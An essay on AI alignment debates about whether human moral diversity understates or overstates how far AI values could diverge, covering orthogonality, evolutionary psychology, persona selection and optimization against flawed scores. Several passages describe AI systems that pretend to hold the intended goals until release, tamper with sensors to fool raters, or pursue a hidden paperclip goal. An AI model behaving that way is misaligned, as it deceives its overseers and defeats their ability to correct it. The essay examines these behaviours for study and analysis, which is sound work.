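# Does human moral diversity understate or overstate how far AI values could diverge?

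## What is being compared

Human societies have held very different moral codes. Rachels and Rachels (2019), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, retell the story of Darius, a king of ancient Persia, who knew that the Greeks cremated their dead fathers and that the Callatians, a people he had come across in India, cooked and ate theirs. Developers now train AI systems that advise people and act for them, and these systems behave as if they preferred some outcomes to others. Researchers who study AI use human moral diversity to consider how far such preferences could depart from human ones. Some think human values cover only a small part of the possible range. Others think people already vary more than systems trained on human writing are likely to.

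The disputed inference starts from a contrast between science and morality. Two societies that have never met will arrive at the same length for the year if both measure it carefully, but their moral codes may differ sharply, and may still differ after the societies meet and argue for centuries. So reality seems to constrain values less than it constrains beliefs, and an AI system could get physics entirely right while valuing almost anything.

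The philosopher John Mackie used the human half of this reasoning in 1977 to argue that there are no moral facts. As Folke Tersman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, Mackie attributed scientific disagreement to speculation from inadequate evidence, but thought that differences between moral codes reflect ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they take part in a monogamous way of life, rather than the reverse. Tersman notes that this explanation works equally well whether or not moral facts exist. It also doesn't imply that a moral code could contain anything, since a people's way of life constrains their code.

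Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the AI half of the comparison in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them. In his phrase, "reality hits back". But a utility function, meaning the ranking of outcomes that an agent acts on, has "unbounded degrees of freedom". If a system's goals produce the desired behaviour in every case that its trainers test and something quite different elsewhere, nothing in the training pushes those goals back into line. Human moral disagreement can lend this argument some support, but the argument would stand even if all human societies agreed about morals, because it rests on what training can correct.

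The human range, the set of moral values that actual people and societies have held, raises two separate questions: whether it indicates how far AI values could diverge, and whether it shows that values are arbitrary. On the first, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) warns that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we judge by the distribution of existing humans. On the second, Kagan's *Answering Moral Skepticism* points out that even if all actual societies accepted the same moral code, they could presumably have accepted a different one. A narrow range could therefore still be arbitrary, and a wide one might not be if each society's code suited its circumstances.

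### Codes, values and judgments

A moral code is the full set of rules that a society teaches and enforces. A judgment about a case is a verdict on one action. A basic value is a general goal, such as security or benevolence, that underlies many rules and verdicts. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten basic values appears in much of the research on AI, makes the same distinction. He writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, while norms and attitudes usually concern particular ones (Schwartz, 2022).

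People can disagree about a case without disagreeing about values. New World Encyclopedia's *Moral relativism* gives the example of two societies that both revere the life of souls. One forbids eating meat because it believes that its ancestors return as animals. The other does not hold that belief and eats meat freely. If they came to agree about reincarnation, they could also come to agree about eating meat.

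In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example of how shared knowledge can resolve moral disagreement. American legislators with opposite views on government control of industry could agree about leaded gasoline once it became clear that the lead was damaging children's brains. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that knowledge would settle every dispute. Philosophy Now's *Making An Effort To Understand* goes further, arguing that attempts to explain moral differences away as factual ones ultimately fail because they neglect specific cases.

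In one well-studied case, the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett asked in 1996 why certain kinds of violence were more common among non-Hispanic white people in the American South than in the North. They traced the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many settlers in the South descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent retaliation deterred cattle theft. The philosopher John Doris and his colleagues argue that ignorance of the facts does not explain this difference, so it might well persist among fully informed people. Philosophers call a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal conditions. Tersman thinks it is too early to estimate confidently how much disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers have not agreed on what counts as a shortcoming in someone's moral thinking.

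Comparisons between people and machines need the same care. A model and a person who give opposite verdicts on a medical treatment may differ only in their beliefs about its side effects. Agreement can also mislead. Two agents may both refuse to steal, one out of concern for the owner and the other out of fear of getting caught, but they will act differently when nobody is watching.

### What "arbitrary" means

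A value is arbitrary here if it could easily have been different because it is not fixed by facts, reasoning or the demands of the situation. The culture of honour shows why the definition includes the situation. Better information might never have changed a herder's mind about his code, so his disagreement with his neighbours may have been radical. But the code was useful where cattle were easy to steal and a fierce reputation protected them, which makes it less arbitrary than a taste with no such explanation.

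In everyday speech, "arbitrary" can also mean open to change at will. In *Orthogonality*, also in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine birds that evolved to find it deeply correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. One bird worries that this makes nests arbitrary. Another replies that her friend loves vanilla seed and cannot decide to prefer chocolate, so his preference is not arbitrary in that sense. But other possible minds need not share it, and no argument would make an alien find vanilla delicious.

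These meanings are easy to confuse. People cannot shake off their concern for their children, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent mind must share it. The opposite confusion matters just as much for AI, because a value that no argument compels may still follow reliably from a particular cause, such as a species' inherited emotions or a particular set of training data. Even if human values were entirely arbitrary, we would still have to look at how developers make AI systems before guessing what those systems will value.

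### Displacement, spread and missing dimensions

The claim that AI values diverge more than human values do can mean several things. Suppose five people take a survey that scores, from 0 to 10, how much weight they give to tradition. Five AI systems in each of two imaginary worlds also take it.

| Group | Scores | Mean | Displacement from people | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
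| People | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | – | 2.0 |
| AI systems, world A | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9 | 4 | 0.6 |
| AI systems, world B | 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |

Displacement is how far the centre of one group's values lies from the centre of another's. Spread is how much the members of one group differ from one another. In world A, the systems are far from the average person and close to one another. In world B, the systems' average matches the human average exactly, but the systems differ from one another about twice as much as the people do. A system in a displaced group can still fall within the human range. In world A, for example, the system that scores 8 has the same score as one of the people.

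A single figure for distance can blur this. Statisticians often use the 2-Wasserstein distance, W, which for two bell curves on one scale works out as:

W² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If we treat the groups in the table as bell curves, W² for world A is 16 + 1.9, or 17.9, and about nine-tenths of it comes from displacement. For world B it is 0 + 4.2, all of it from spread. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this measure with ten dimensions, one for each Schwartz value. It compares language models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey whose seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. It also reports distance from the human average and dispersion separately. Dispersion here is how much each model's own answers varied across 150,000 queries, so a model with low dispersion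 can still differ a good deal from other models.

Whether displacement or spread matters more depends on the question. For someone who fears a single, very powerful system, that system's displacement matters more. Spread matters more for predicting a system that nobody has built yet. It also matters to anyone who hopes that several AI systems would catch each other's moral mistakes, since the systems in world A would tend to make the same ones.

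Values could also diverge in a third way, which neither column of the table would show. Human surveys have no item about the number of stones in a nest, so one of Yudkowsky and Soares's birds could score 5 on tradition, match the human average on the other nine Schwartz values, and look like an ordinary person. An AI system might likewise value something that no human culture has cared about and no psychologist has thought to ask about. Survey results can therefore reveal divergence, but they cannot set an upper limit on it. A claim about hidden values is also hard to refute, so anyone who makes it needs evidence from what the systems do or how they work inside, and cannot treat the lack of survey evidence as support.

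### Pretraining and post-training

A language model gets whatever values it has from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of mostly human text. After each batch of predictions, gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. To predict sermons, court judgments and angry letters well, the model has to pick up many moral outlooks, but it need not settle on any one of them. In post-training, developers shape the model's behavior by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people or other models rate more highly, or for success at tasks such as writing code that passes a test. Zhang and colleagues compare models straight after pretraining with tuned versions of the same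 models, which helps separate the effects of the two stages.

People who expect AI values to stay near human ones base much of their case on pretraining, which trains models on a record of human behaviour. Their opponents reply that this record is no substitute for a human brain, with its emotions and drives. Yudkowsky argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that evolution has made those emotions and drives nearly universal in our species.

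### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of how strange AI values could be usually turn to what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A very intelligent agent could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

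Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis with a story about titanium cubes. A competent person who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them, however dull the work. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a mind with the same ability whose final goal is to make cubes. It would have no further purpose that could make the cubes seem pointless, so more intelligence would only make it better at producing them. It might ace an ethics exam without changing its goal.

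Moral facts, if there are any, would not automatically refute the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argues that an agent could be excellent at planning yet lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp such facts or act on them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* counters that an agent vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann might work out that some things are not worth doing. It adds that we should not assume fixed desires would prevent this, since developers train AI systems and cannot write values directly into them. This is a reasonable doubt about where training and reflection would lead. It is much weaker evidence that a brilliant maker of cubes is impossible, and the thesis claims only that such an agent is possible.

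Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise treats it as a statement about which designs are possible, not about what a researcher would want to build. Readers often take it to claim more. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three claims: that almost any pairing of goals and intelligence is possible, that unfriendly AI is reasonably likely, and that intelligence gives no information about goals. In a small poll for the essay, 14 of 16 respondents chose the reading on which intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose mere possibility, so the polls mostly show that answers depend on the wording. The claims still differ greatly, just as a person can type almost any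 string of letters but nearly everything people type consists of words.

To predict which of the possible goals an agent is likely to have, we need to know something about how it came to exist. Bostrom lists three ways to predict an agent's aims: from what competent designers intended, from a human template that the agent inherits, and from intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, that help with almost any final goal. The inheritance he had in mind was a detailed digital copy of a human brain. Pretraining on human text passes on less, since it copies what people wrote but not their brains.

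## The case that human variation understates AI divergence

Nearly all humans inherit the same evolved emotions, drives and learning biases. People who expect AI values to diverge widely argue from this uniformity that human moral diversity shows how different surroundings affect one kind of brain, and is little evidence about other kinds of minds. Much of their case predates language models and comes from evolutionary biology and thought experiments about other species.

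### Why human brains share a design

The biological argument comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who asked in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) how people could all be genetically unique and still have a common nature. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped our ancestors, or their relatives, to reproduce. The eye is an adaptation, and they argue that the mental machinery behind sexual jealousy is too. Building a complex adaptation takes hundreds or thousands of genes working together. But a child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a combination that worked well in one person rarely reaches the next generation whole. The genes can therefore depend on one another only if practically everyone has all of them.

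In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each found independently in a tenth of the population. The chance that any one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. More generally, the chance of having all n genes, each with frequency p, is pⁿ. With fifty genes, each present in 90% of people, only about one person in 200 would have the full set. A gene that helps only alongside the others therefore gives little advantage until they are widespread. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations evolve one gene at a time, each spreading after the genes it depends on have become nearly universal.

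Men and women are only an apparent counterexample, because they have almost the same genes even though their bodies differ in many coordinated ways. A man carries nearly all the genes for building a uterus, but a switch on the Y chromosome makes him develop as a male. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines sex. Tooby and Cosmides expect that any distinct personality types in humans mostly develop as the alligator sexes do, with everyone inheriting the capacity for all the types and circumstances determining which one appears. For example, a child might become aggressive where others pick on the timid, or peaceful where fighting is punished.

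The theory therefore allows for a lot of visible moral variety. Two societies could have opposite rules about revenge but the same inherited capacity for anger. Genes also make people differ, but Tooby and Cosmides think these differences are mostly of degree, as when two people have the same mechanism for aggression but one is more easily provoked. They attribute much of our genetic variety to parasites, which adapt to one host's proteins and then have more trouble infecting a host whose proteins differ. They compare this to three houses built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the others, even though all three have the same floor plan.

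Research on the heritability of moral attitudes can miss what people have in common, because heritability measures how far genetic differences explain the differences between people. The heritability of having two legs is therefore about zero, even though our genes specify two legs. Similarly, a study might find that genes explain little of the variation in a moral attitude even if that attitude rests on machinery everyone inherits.

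### From human brains to minds in general

Tooby and Cosmides were writing for personality psychologists and drew no conclusion about the values of machines, but Yudkowsky did. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes humour, storytelling, promises and jealousy. These traits are so familiar that anthropologists hardly bother to report that a newly discovered tribe tells stories. Yudkowsky thinks this familiarity leads people to expect the same traits in every mind. He gives the example of film robots that stay calm until enough stress makes them lose their temper and show it on their faces.

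According to Yudkowsky, even Einstein had very nearly the same brain design as the village idiot. But the rule that keeps complex adaptations uniform does not constrain engineers. When a reader asked whether it applied to ideas, he answered that human artefacts and ideas can change in many coordinated ways at once. Two AI systems could therefore differ in their basic design in a way that two people cannot.

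His real example of something alien is natural selection, which has produced wings and immune systems without feeling joy or anger. This shows that intricate design does not require human emotions. But natural selection is a poor guide to the values of an artificial mind, because it makes no plans and has no model of the world. A system that plans and holds conversations has more in common with a person than natural selection does.

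### Empathy as a by-product

An AI's lack of a human brain would matter less if every intelligent mind had to develop something like kindness. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness grew out of a shortcut for predicting other people. Our ancestors lived in groups where it helped to know who was a friend and who was about to turn on them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had one similar to everyone else's, so they could guess what a rival felt by imagining themselves in the rival's position and noticing their own reaction. People also partly feel what they imagine, which is why they wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that much of human sympathy started this way.

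They argue that gradient descent cannot take the same shortcut because an AI system does not start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes or pain signals, so it has to learn about stubbed toes as a fact about something unlike itself. Such a system could predict human suffering very accurately without feeling anything about it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess and admit that the real history is probably more complicated. Darwin questioned a similar idea in *The Descent of Man*. Adam Smith had argued that seeing another person in pain revives memories of our own. Darwin could not see how this explained why we feel so much more for someone we love than for a stranger, since both should revive the same memories. He thought natural selection had strengthened sympathy directly, because communities with many sympathetic members flourished. If he was right, sympathy is more than an accident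 of how we predict one another, and other social species could have evolved it in other ways. But this gives no reason to expect sympathy in an AI, which did not evolve in a community, unless training supplies some substitute. Those who expect AI values to stay near ours think that learning from human text supplies it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI to a robot arm. Blood solves problems of building with living tissue, so a metal arm that runs on electricity doesn't need it. But someone who had studied only human arms might expect a mechanical one to need blood and soft skin, since a human arm fails without them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendship and kindness likewise solved problems our ancestors had, and that an AI system can do similar work by other means.

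People learn much of their morality from other people, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that culture had its effects because it acted on a particular kind of brain, so an AI system raised as parents raise a child might not learn the same morality. They credit Christianity with a large role in the decline of slavery, through its teaching that God made all human beings, and they are not confident that humanity would have arrived at universal moral concern by another path. A different species would have responded differently to the same teaching, and the differences would have grown over its later history.

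Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups, for example, might have evolved to care about relatives precisely in proportion to shared descent, and never extended that care to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares still think universal kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI system trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

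One argument treats human moral diversity as "a bad sign". If an engineer had used natural selection to produce a species with particular aims, the differences between individuals would count as a failure, because engineers want the same result every time. This argument is about spread, whereas the argument from shared brains is mainly about displacement. It is the weaker of the two because natural selection had no such aim and involved no test for uniform values. Developers do test their models, and they can copy a model's weights exactly, so a million copies start out with the same values. But copying also reproduces any mistake in those values, and it doesn't make the next training run produce the same values as the last.

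### Bees, termites and haters

Darwin used an imagined species to separate having a conscience from having a human one. He believed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. Hunger is brief and hard to recall vividly after a meal, while the attachment to companions is always present. An animal that could remember its past would feel dissatisfied when it recalled times a passing desire had won out over that attachment. Darwin thought the idea of "ought" begins with this feeling. Language then lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens obedience to them.

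The content of that conscience would depend on the animal. Darwin wrote that if people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin replied that human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. His reply shows that intelligence had not always led humans to milder methods, but it leaves open what people in those societies, or the bees, would have concluded after more reflection. The Darwin Correspondence Project notes that the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutality of bees moral. She feared that general acceptance of his theory would end human virtue. Even if she was right about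 that danger, the theory could still be true.

Darwin's bee example only partly supports the case for wide divergence. He thought the content of conscience could vary enormously, but that an intelligent social animal would almost inevitably have one. His claim does not cover an intelligent system without social instincts, which might have no conscience.

The philosopher Michael Ruse made a similar point using termites, which eat one another's faeces to regain the digestive parasites they lose when they moult. He argued in *Evolutionary Ethics* (1986) that if humans had evolved along similar lines, our highest moral duties would have been very strange. He and the biologist Edward O. Wilson also imagined aliens who consider cannibalism and the killing of parents natural and correct. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), they held that moral codes depend on inherited biases in how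 minds develop. Humans share these biases, so their cultures tend to converge, but a species with other biases could have a radically different ethic.

Ruse considers a possible Kantian reply. The termite-people's odd duty keeps them alive, so it may follow from the same prohibition on suicide that Kant thought binding on us. They would then share our deeper values but live in different circumstances, like the two societies that disagree about eating meat. The hive-bees may be a similar case, since Darwin thought their instincts served the good of the community. Both species' moral codes could therefore differ from ours much more than their basic values do.

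That reply works less well for two other species that Ruse invents. One consists of "superbrains", who calculate at every moment what will benefit them and cooperate without any sense of obligation. Members of the other species hate everyone and believe that they ought to. They might still work together and allow one another some liberty, because each knows that the others hate them too and fears provoking them. Ruse compares them to the superpowers of his day. An observer who saw only their behaviour might mistake it for decency, at least until one of them became strong enough not to fear the others.

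Ruse thinks humans did not evolve superbrains partly because such a brain would use a lot of resources and be too slow to decide whether to save a child from a speeding bus before the bus hit the child. A fast computer might not be too slow, so AI may lack at least one of the pressures that gave people moral feelings.

In a survey of how philosophers have used extraterrestrials, Asla (2017) reports that Ruse questioned whether the prohibition of rape would hold on other planets, since it may depend on contingent facts such as our having sexes. But Asla also reports that Ruse proposed that humans and aliens might share an understanding of causes and the principle of the greatest happiness.

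People can easily invent species that could never exist. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, retells a parable about a professor who boasts to a saddler of his imaginative saddle design. The saddler answers that he would be just as imaginative if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather. *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, quotes the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, who finds it hard to tell whether the laws of nature allow a moral species of social insects. He suggests that human morality grew out of our long childhood, which requires lasting bonds between parents and help from other adults. If so, a moral species of social insects may be impossible. But this would hardly be reassuring about AI, since no AI system has had such a childhood.

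### Are people really so alike?

The genetic argument allows some inherited differences, and Tooby and Cosmides discuss several exceptions. A single gene can give some populations a useful trait that others lack, such as the ability to digest milk sugar. Selection can also preserve several types at once if each does better when it is rare. The standard example is a contest over a prize worth V, in which "hawks" fight and "doves" back down. When two hawks meet, the loser suffers an injury equivalent to a loss of C. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a proportion of hawks equal to V/C. With a prize worth 2 and an injury equivalent to a loss of 8, a quarter of the population will be hawks. Hawks do worse than doves above that proportion, because they injure one another more often, and better below it, because more of their opponents back down.

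Some researchers apply this reasoning to morality. They argue that no single temperament did best in all the social settings where humans evolved, so selection may have kept several, each inclining people towards different moral attitudes. Tooby and Cosmides can accept a stable mixture of strategies, but they deny that each strategy could have its own large set of genes. They expect the mixture to come from a universal capacity controlled by a cue or a genetic switch.

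Yudkowsky's version is stricter, and a commenter on his post found a weakness in it. Suppose gene B is useful only with gene A, and 20% of the population has A. B then brings a fifth of the benefit it would bring if everyone had A, which may be enough for B to spread if it does no harm on its own. Complex adaptations may still tend towards universality, but not with the strict necessity Yudkowsky describes.

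A broader objection is that minds can come to differ considerably without any new complex machinery. Modern humans began to spread across the world about 50,000 years ago, which is probably too recent for new complex adaptations to have evolved, but simple changes can evolve much faster. People domesticated dogs from wolves about 15,000 years ago, and most of today's breeds are at most a couple of centuries old. A border collie typically learns a new command after five repetitions, while a basset hound may need eighty or more. In Russia, forty years of selective breeding turned wild foxes into animals that enjoy human company. These cases show that adjustments to shared machinery can change behaviour greatly, which makes Yudkowsky's description of people as "very nearly clones" misleading about how similarly they will act. They do not show that human groups differ in anything like the same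 way, because breeders select much more strictly than nature usually does.

This objection does less to weaken the conclusion about AI. If small inherited differences can give people different moral temperaments, then human moral diversity reflects some differences in brains as well as surroundings. But human brains all share one basic design, and if modest changes to it can noticeably alter values, the values of a system with a different design could differ even more. The objection would support the other side only if people already varied about as much as minds can, and nothing in the genetics suggests they do.

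### From possible to likely

Even if shared evolved psychology explains why human values are so similar, a system without it might still have similar values, because something else could produce them. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, although dolphins descend from land mammals, because both have to move quickly through water.

The robot arm can illustrate this possibility as well as the one Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. It has no blood, but it usually has joints and something to grip with, because reaching for and holding objects is hard without them. To use the analogy as evidence about AI, we would need to know whether concern for others is like blood, which belongs to one way of building an arm, or like a joint, which the task requires. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is like blood, but their reasons come from a conjectural history of our own species. AI also differs from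 a robot arm because engineers can design the arm without consulting any record of how people move, whereas pretraining makes a model imitate what people have written.

The same caution applies to their comparison with aliens. The 1% illustrates how rare universal kindness might be, and no one has a sample of alien species from which to calculate the real figure. They give AI lower odds because training follows a different course from human history. That is a good reason to expect some divergence from human values, but how much depends on how much of those values a model can learn from the record of what people say and do.

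## The case that human variation overstates AI divergence

People who expect AI values to stay close to human values think training on human writing matters more than lacking a human brain. Some also expect AI systems to differ from one another less than people do, because the systems learn from much the same text while every person has a different upbringing.

### Grace's argument from learning

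In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions the usual arguments that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. She argues that people would probably still have somewhat different values after any amount of reflection, so human values occupy a region in the space of possible values rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fell within that region, a future it shaped would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by a person other than you. Even your own values may cover a region, since chance could affect which conclusions you reach.

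Grace describes a larger region around this one, made up of values that incentives can keep in check. Very bad people mostly avoid doing terrible things because they would not benefit from them. She expects incentives to keep a smaller range of values in check for advanced AI systems than for people.

Nobody expects training to reproduce human values exactly. But if some error is harmless, a pessimist has to show that the likely error is too large, and Grace says no one knows how close AI values need to be to human ones. She concedes that you might lose a great deal if someone else's values decided the future, but that would be a reason to worry about other people as well as AI.

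Grace uses d for the distance between human goals and the goals of an AI system trained to share them. Any finite set of examples leaves some gap between what the trainers meant and what the system learned. But if people also learn much of their morality from examples, the differences between people come from a similar process, so d should be about as large as those differences. Developers can also supply more examples than any child sees, which should make d smaller.

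A standard statistical result gives a rough idea of how much more data could help. If a learner estimates an average from n independent examples that vary with standard deviation σ, the typical error is σ/√n. That is about a tenth of σ with 100 examples and a thousandth with a million. AI systems that learned this way would end up close to the human average (small displacement) and close to one another (small spread).

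This is optimistic in two ways. First, Tooby, Cosmides and Yudkowsky would say that people draw similar lessons from their examples because they inherit similar brains, which an AI system does not. Second, more data removes only random error. Averaging a million readings from a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms gives a precise weight that is two kilograms too high.

Grace's evidence that d is small includes computer-generated faces. Image programs trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. She uses this to argue against value fragility, the claim that optimizing hard for slightly wrong values yields a nearly worthless outcome. She thinks that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

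### Errors that more examples do not fix

Grace makes one large exception, for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until its developers release it. Training might accidentally produce such a system, and its real goals "could be just about anything", because it would give the right answers in training whatever they were. She finds it plausible that d is very small if developers avoid creating one, but she does not argue that they will.

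Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, point out this omission. They expect systems to end up with unintended goals unless researchers find ways to prevent this. Another of their objections applies even to systems that are not deceptive, and concerns which situations a system scores wrongly. Let U(s) be how good a situation s really is, and U′(s) the score a system gives it. If U and U′ never differ by more than a small amount ε, a system that picks the situation with the highest U′ does almost as well as possible. At worst it overrates its choice by ε and underrates the best alternative by ε, so it loses at most 2ε.

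But U′ could also be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few cases. Jenner and Treutlein give the example of a system that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. Those people would rate the result highly, so training on their ratings would reward the tampering. Suppose a system scores 999 of its thousand possible plans correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is disastrous. If the system imitates a typical plan, it will almost never choose the disastrous one, but if it searches for the highest score, it will choose that plan every time.

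Human disagreement contains little of this kind of error. As Jenner and Treutlein note, presumably everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it. We can therefore learn little from the distance between two people's values about how wrong a system could go when its raters are fooled. Collecting more ratings would not help if the raters make the same mistake each time. Jenner and Treutlein think it would be unsafe to optimize even for a perfect prediction of what people would say about any pair of outcomes.

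They answer the face example in a similar way. A program that generates faces imitates existing ones. If it instead searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, it produces something that isn't a face. Developers who want a system to outperform every human have no examples of that performance for it to imitate, so they may need this kind of search.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to systems that maximize a score, and less to systems that mostly imitate. Language models are trained in both ways, since pretraining has them imitate human text and post-training adds rewards. How human their values are depends partly on how post-training changes what they learned in pretraining.

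### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a detailed answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and say they are naming and testing an idea that many others had already discussed.

To predict text about people, a model has to keep track of what those people want and believe. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story completed by a version of Claude that had only been pretrained. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. The story makes sense only if David's motives differ from Linda's and she is unaware of them. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas", which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

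Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, which answers users. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose that after pretraining, a model gives equal weight to two possible Assistants, one careful and one careless. The careful one would give a certain kind of answer 90% of the time, and the careless one 30% of the time. One training example with that answer makes the careful character three times as likely as the careless one. After five such examples, the odds are 3⁵, or 243 to 1. The model could already simulate a careful character, so training did not have to build one from nothing.

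Several findings fit this idea, though Marks and colleagues think a strict version, in which post-training does nothing except shift the odds, is probably too strong. Researchers trained one model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any examples of Pangolin's responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German. Marks and colleagues also wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a resolution not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, and suspect that the model drew on fictional AI systems from its pretraining.

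Researchers have also found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Another study found that less than 1% of models' internal features exist only after post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, which would make models look more humanlike than they are.

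If this account is right, dangerous behaviour in an AI system should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from drives no one could have predicted. Its values might then lie within the human range, but that range includes the values of tyrants. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that models inherit humanlike motivations and that post-training selects among them. He still worries that a model could pick up a love of power from fiction, or take what it reads about ethics to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves extinction for eating animals.

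The available characters also go beyond actual people. An expert quoted in TIME (2026) says that language models can play mythical and non-human roles. Marks and colleagues report that features related to chatbots and video-game characters are often active when a model talks to users.

Developers may even want an Assistant that differs from people in some ways. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic hopes to produce, calls Claude humanlike in many ways but not human. For example, Claude can run as many copies at once and can lack lasting memory. Marks and colleagues want to add training stories about AI systems that are comfortable with being switched off, because existing fiction contains few such characters. A model that learned this attitude would differ from most people, as its developers intended.

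### The size of mind-space

Persona selection concerns one way of making an AI system, whereas arguments for wide divergence often start from the much larger space of all possible minds. In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky described this space as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner, and compared humans to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours.

In *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that this picture is misleading because real data with many dimensions rarely fill the space available to them. A black-and-white image with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs occupy a tiny, intricately shaped part of it. Pope expects that the minds developers could build soon would likewise occupy a very small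 part of the space of possible minds, so we could infer little from the overall size of that space about how far apart two of them are.

He thinks training data will be the main influence on where in that small part a system falls. Most of the data for powerful systems is human text, much of it from a single collection of web pages called Common Crawl. He also thinks brains and language models learn in similar ways, mostly from prediction and less from reward. People's experiences are quite diverse, so he concludes that human minds are spread more widely among the minds we could soon build than one would expect. This is the most direct statement of the view that human diversity overstates how far AI systems will diverge.

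Pope's technical evidence is mainly about how much networks differ from one another. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. In another, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and the combination worked. Both results suggest that similar training produces similar networks, but they are not evidence that those networks' values would be close to human values.

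A commenter on Pope's post made a related objection. If minds vary along 40 dimensions and people are all alike on 37 of them, the space is far smaller than Yudkowsky's image suggests, but humans still occupy a small part of it. An AI system could differ from all of us on those 37 dimensions. Pope replied that training on human data can bring a system close to us on the dimensions related to values, even if its design is different. He conceded that huge gaps remain between what a language model and a human brain learn from.

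Pope also argues that some goals are easier to instil than others. In deep learning, he says, success at instilling a tendency roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. Yudkowsky had said that it would be hard to get an AI system to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Pope answers that there are almost no examples of anyone pursuing that goal, but a great many of people acting on ordinary human values. His argument suggests that present methods are more likely to produce a system with recognizable aims than one whose only goal is to copy strawberries, though it does not refute the orthogonality thesis.

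### Predicting a motive and having it

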